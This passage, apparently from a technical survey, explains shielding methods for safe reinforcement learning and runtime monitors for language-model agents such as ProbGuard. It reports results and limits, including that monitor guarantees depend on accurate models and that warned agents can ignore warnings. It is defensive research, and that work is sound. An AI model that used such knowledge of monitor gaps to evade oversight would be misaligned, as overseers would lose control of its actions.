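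The agent also learns a task policy that maximises reward, a backup policy that minimises violations, and two safety critics that estimate future violations. The critics help when a danger lies beyond the end of a simulated run. In Goodall and Belardinelli's illustration, a robot that looks two steps ahead gets onto a conveyor belt because it can't tell that the belt ends in acid. A critic can learn that the belt itself is dangerous.

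In Goodall and Belardinelli's Atari experiments, the requirement was a probability of at least 0.9 of staying safe for 30 steps. Before each action, the shield did the following:

1. It simulated 512 runs of 15 steps in the world model, starting with the proposed action and continuing with the task policy.
2. It added a critic's estimate for the time after step 15 and counted a run as safe if the total predicted cost was below the cost of one violation at step 30.
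3. It allowed the action if at least 99% of the runs were safe. Otherwise, the backup policy acted.

The shield required 99% of runs to be safe, instead of 90%, to account for an estimation error of 0.09. So it allowed an action only if at most five of the 512 runs were unsafe.

Their first bound, which assumes a perfect model, is Hoeffding's formula. A second theorem covers learned models. It guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

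m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

and if, in every state, the model's distribution over next states is within ε/n of the true one, where n is the horizon. The distance between the distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event.

With the Atari settings, the theorem requires the model to be off by at most 0.09/30 = 0.003 in every state. Even with a model that accurate, 512 runs guarantee only about 75% confidence in each check. The theorem also doesn't cover errors in the critics' estimates. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the accuracy condition is strong, and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. Training the world model reduces a related measure of error, but doesn't show that the error has fallen below 0.003. Their formula for learning a sufficiently accurate model would require about 11 million tries of each action in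 each state, even for a grid world with four actions and four possible next states.

The evidence that the method works is therefore mostly experimental. The table compares the learning algorithm DreamerV3 without a shield, with an adjustable penalty, and with the shield. Violations are totals over ten million training steps.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
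|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21% to 97% compared with no shield. In Seaquest and Assault, it also greatly increased the best score, probably because avoiding damage helps the player score. But the results come from one training run per game, and tens of thousands of violations remained in most games. In Enduro, two standard agents without a shield or a world model had fewer violations than the shielded agent. The shield offers little protection early in training, when the agent is still learning the world model, the critics and the backup policy.

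In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) moved on to Safety Gym, where simulated robots drive to a goal past hazards. The original method gave erratic results there. They suspected that the two policies conflicted, with the task policy repeatedly heading through a hazard and the backup policy repeatedly braking. They therefore also penalised the task policy for predicted violations. The table shows averages over five training runs for the simplest version of this penalty.

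| Environment | Violations, shield and penalty | Violations, adjustable penalty only | Return, shield and penalty | Return, adjustable penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield reduced the agents' reward in all three environments. When agents trained ten times as long in PointGoal1, the version with the simple penalty appeared to become unstable. Two versions that also weaken the learning signal from unsafe behaviour remained more stable.

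The original shield tests whether the task policy is likely to stay safe. If it isn't, the backup policy takes over, but by then it may be too late to keep the agent safe. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli instead test whether the backup policy could still keep the agent safe after the proposed action. This test can use known transition probabilities, estimated ones or a risk estimate learned without a model. Only the version with known probabilities guarantees safety from the start of training. A version for larger tasks again uses DreamerV3, and its guarantee still depends on an accurate world model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead uses Gaussian processes, which also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

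### Noisy sensors

An accurate model is of little use if the robot's current state is unknown. The probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues account for this by treating sensor readings as probabilities. Suppose the camera gives a 0.3 probability that someone is standing in a doorway, and a rule states that driving on is unsafe if someone is there. Driving on is then safe with probability 0.7, and waiting with probability 1. If the robot would otherwise choose each with probability 0.5, the shield lowers the probability of driving on to 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. A shield that used only the camera's most likely reading would treat the doorway as empty and leave that probability at 0.5.

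The computed probability is right only if the sensor's probabilities are right. If people are in the doorway in 60% of the cases where the camera gives a 0.3 probability that someone is there, driving on is safe with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7. The original method also considers only the next step. Goodall and Belardinelli extend it to several steps in one of their Safety Gym versions, using estimates from the world model.

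### Dynamic shielding

Waga and colleagues' dynamic shielding starts without a model of the environment. Heck and colleagues describe such methods as building an approximate safety model by automata learning while the agent trains. Automata learning constructs a state machine from recorded runs, treating two histories as the same state if the records show no relevant difference between them. If the parcel robot has hit the glass door after arriving from the left, the learned model may therefore predict a collision after arriving from the right, before the robot has tried that approach.

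The same generalisation can cause mistakes. If the floor is slippery only on the right, the model may treat two situations that need different braking distances as the same. The shield also can't predict a kind of harm that doesn't appear in any record, so some violations early in training are likely. Heck and colleagues note that learned models can support provable safety if their accuracy is formally guaranteed. Such guarantees again require enough data.

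### Agents that run on language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to agents that use a large language model to choose their actions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) monitors a simulated household robot that runs on GPT-4o-mini. One rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. *ProbGuard* describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and estimates a Markov chain from the robot's recorded behaviour. In the paper's example, 184 recorded steps start with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, and 31 of them end with the stove on, so the estimated probability is about 0.17.

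At each step, the model checker PRISM computes P=?[G ¬unsafe], the probability of staying safe from the current state onward, or the monitor looks up a stored value. If the probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, though the agent can ignore the warning.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
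| Stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings led to fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than stopping the agent at θ = 0.5. But the unsafe rate of 14.1% is above the 10% one might expect from a threshold of 0.9, because the threshold determines when the monitor intervenes and doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. The Markov chain is also based on the agent's behaviour without warnings, so it can't be used to predict how safe the agent will be once it receives them.

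Wang and colleagues worked at a small scale, learning each chain from 30 runs and running timing tests with up to 32 abstract states. They calculate that certifying the household models to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs per task. Even simply counting the safe runs among 30 would allow an error of about 0.25 at the same confidence, by Hoeffding's formula. They present the experiments as a test of whether the monitor is useful, not as a certification.

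The monitor was also tested on the Apollo driving system, which doesn't use a language model. In all seven scenarios that ended in a violation, it gave a warning beforehand. In scenarios without a violation, it raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

Even with enough runs, the chain might be wrong. It assumes the future depends only on the current abstract state, but a language model's next action can depend on anything in its conversation so far. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical bounds don't cover this error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also fits Markov chains to recorded runs of language-model agents. It tests how well the chain fits the data and treats its reliability figures as meaningful only if the fit is good.

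Some methods avoid estimating the language model's behaviour from recorded runs. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, some verification systems allow the language model to make any choice at each step, much like a player outside the coalition in ATL. This needs no data on the model's behaviour, but it can rule out plans that the model would almost always carry out safely. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the language model as the policy of a known MDP and checks the resulting Markov chain against PCTL properties with Storm. The policy has no memory, so its choice depends only on the current state, but the checker needs that choice for every reachable state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PCTL to the text a language model generates, so it doesn't cover what happens when an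 agent acts on that text.
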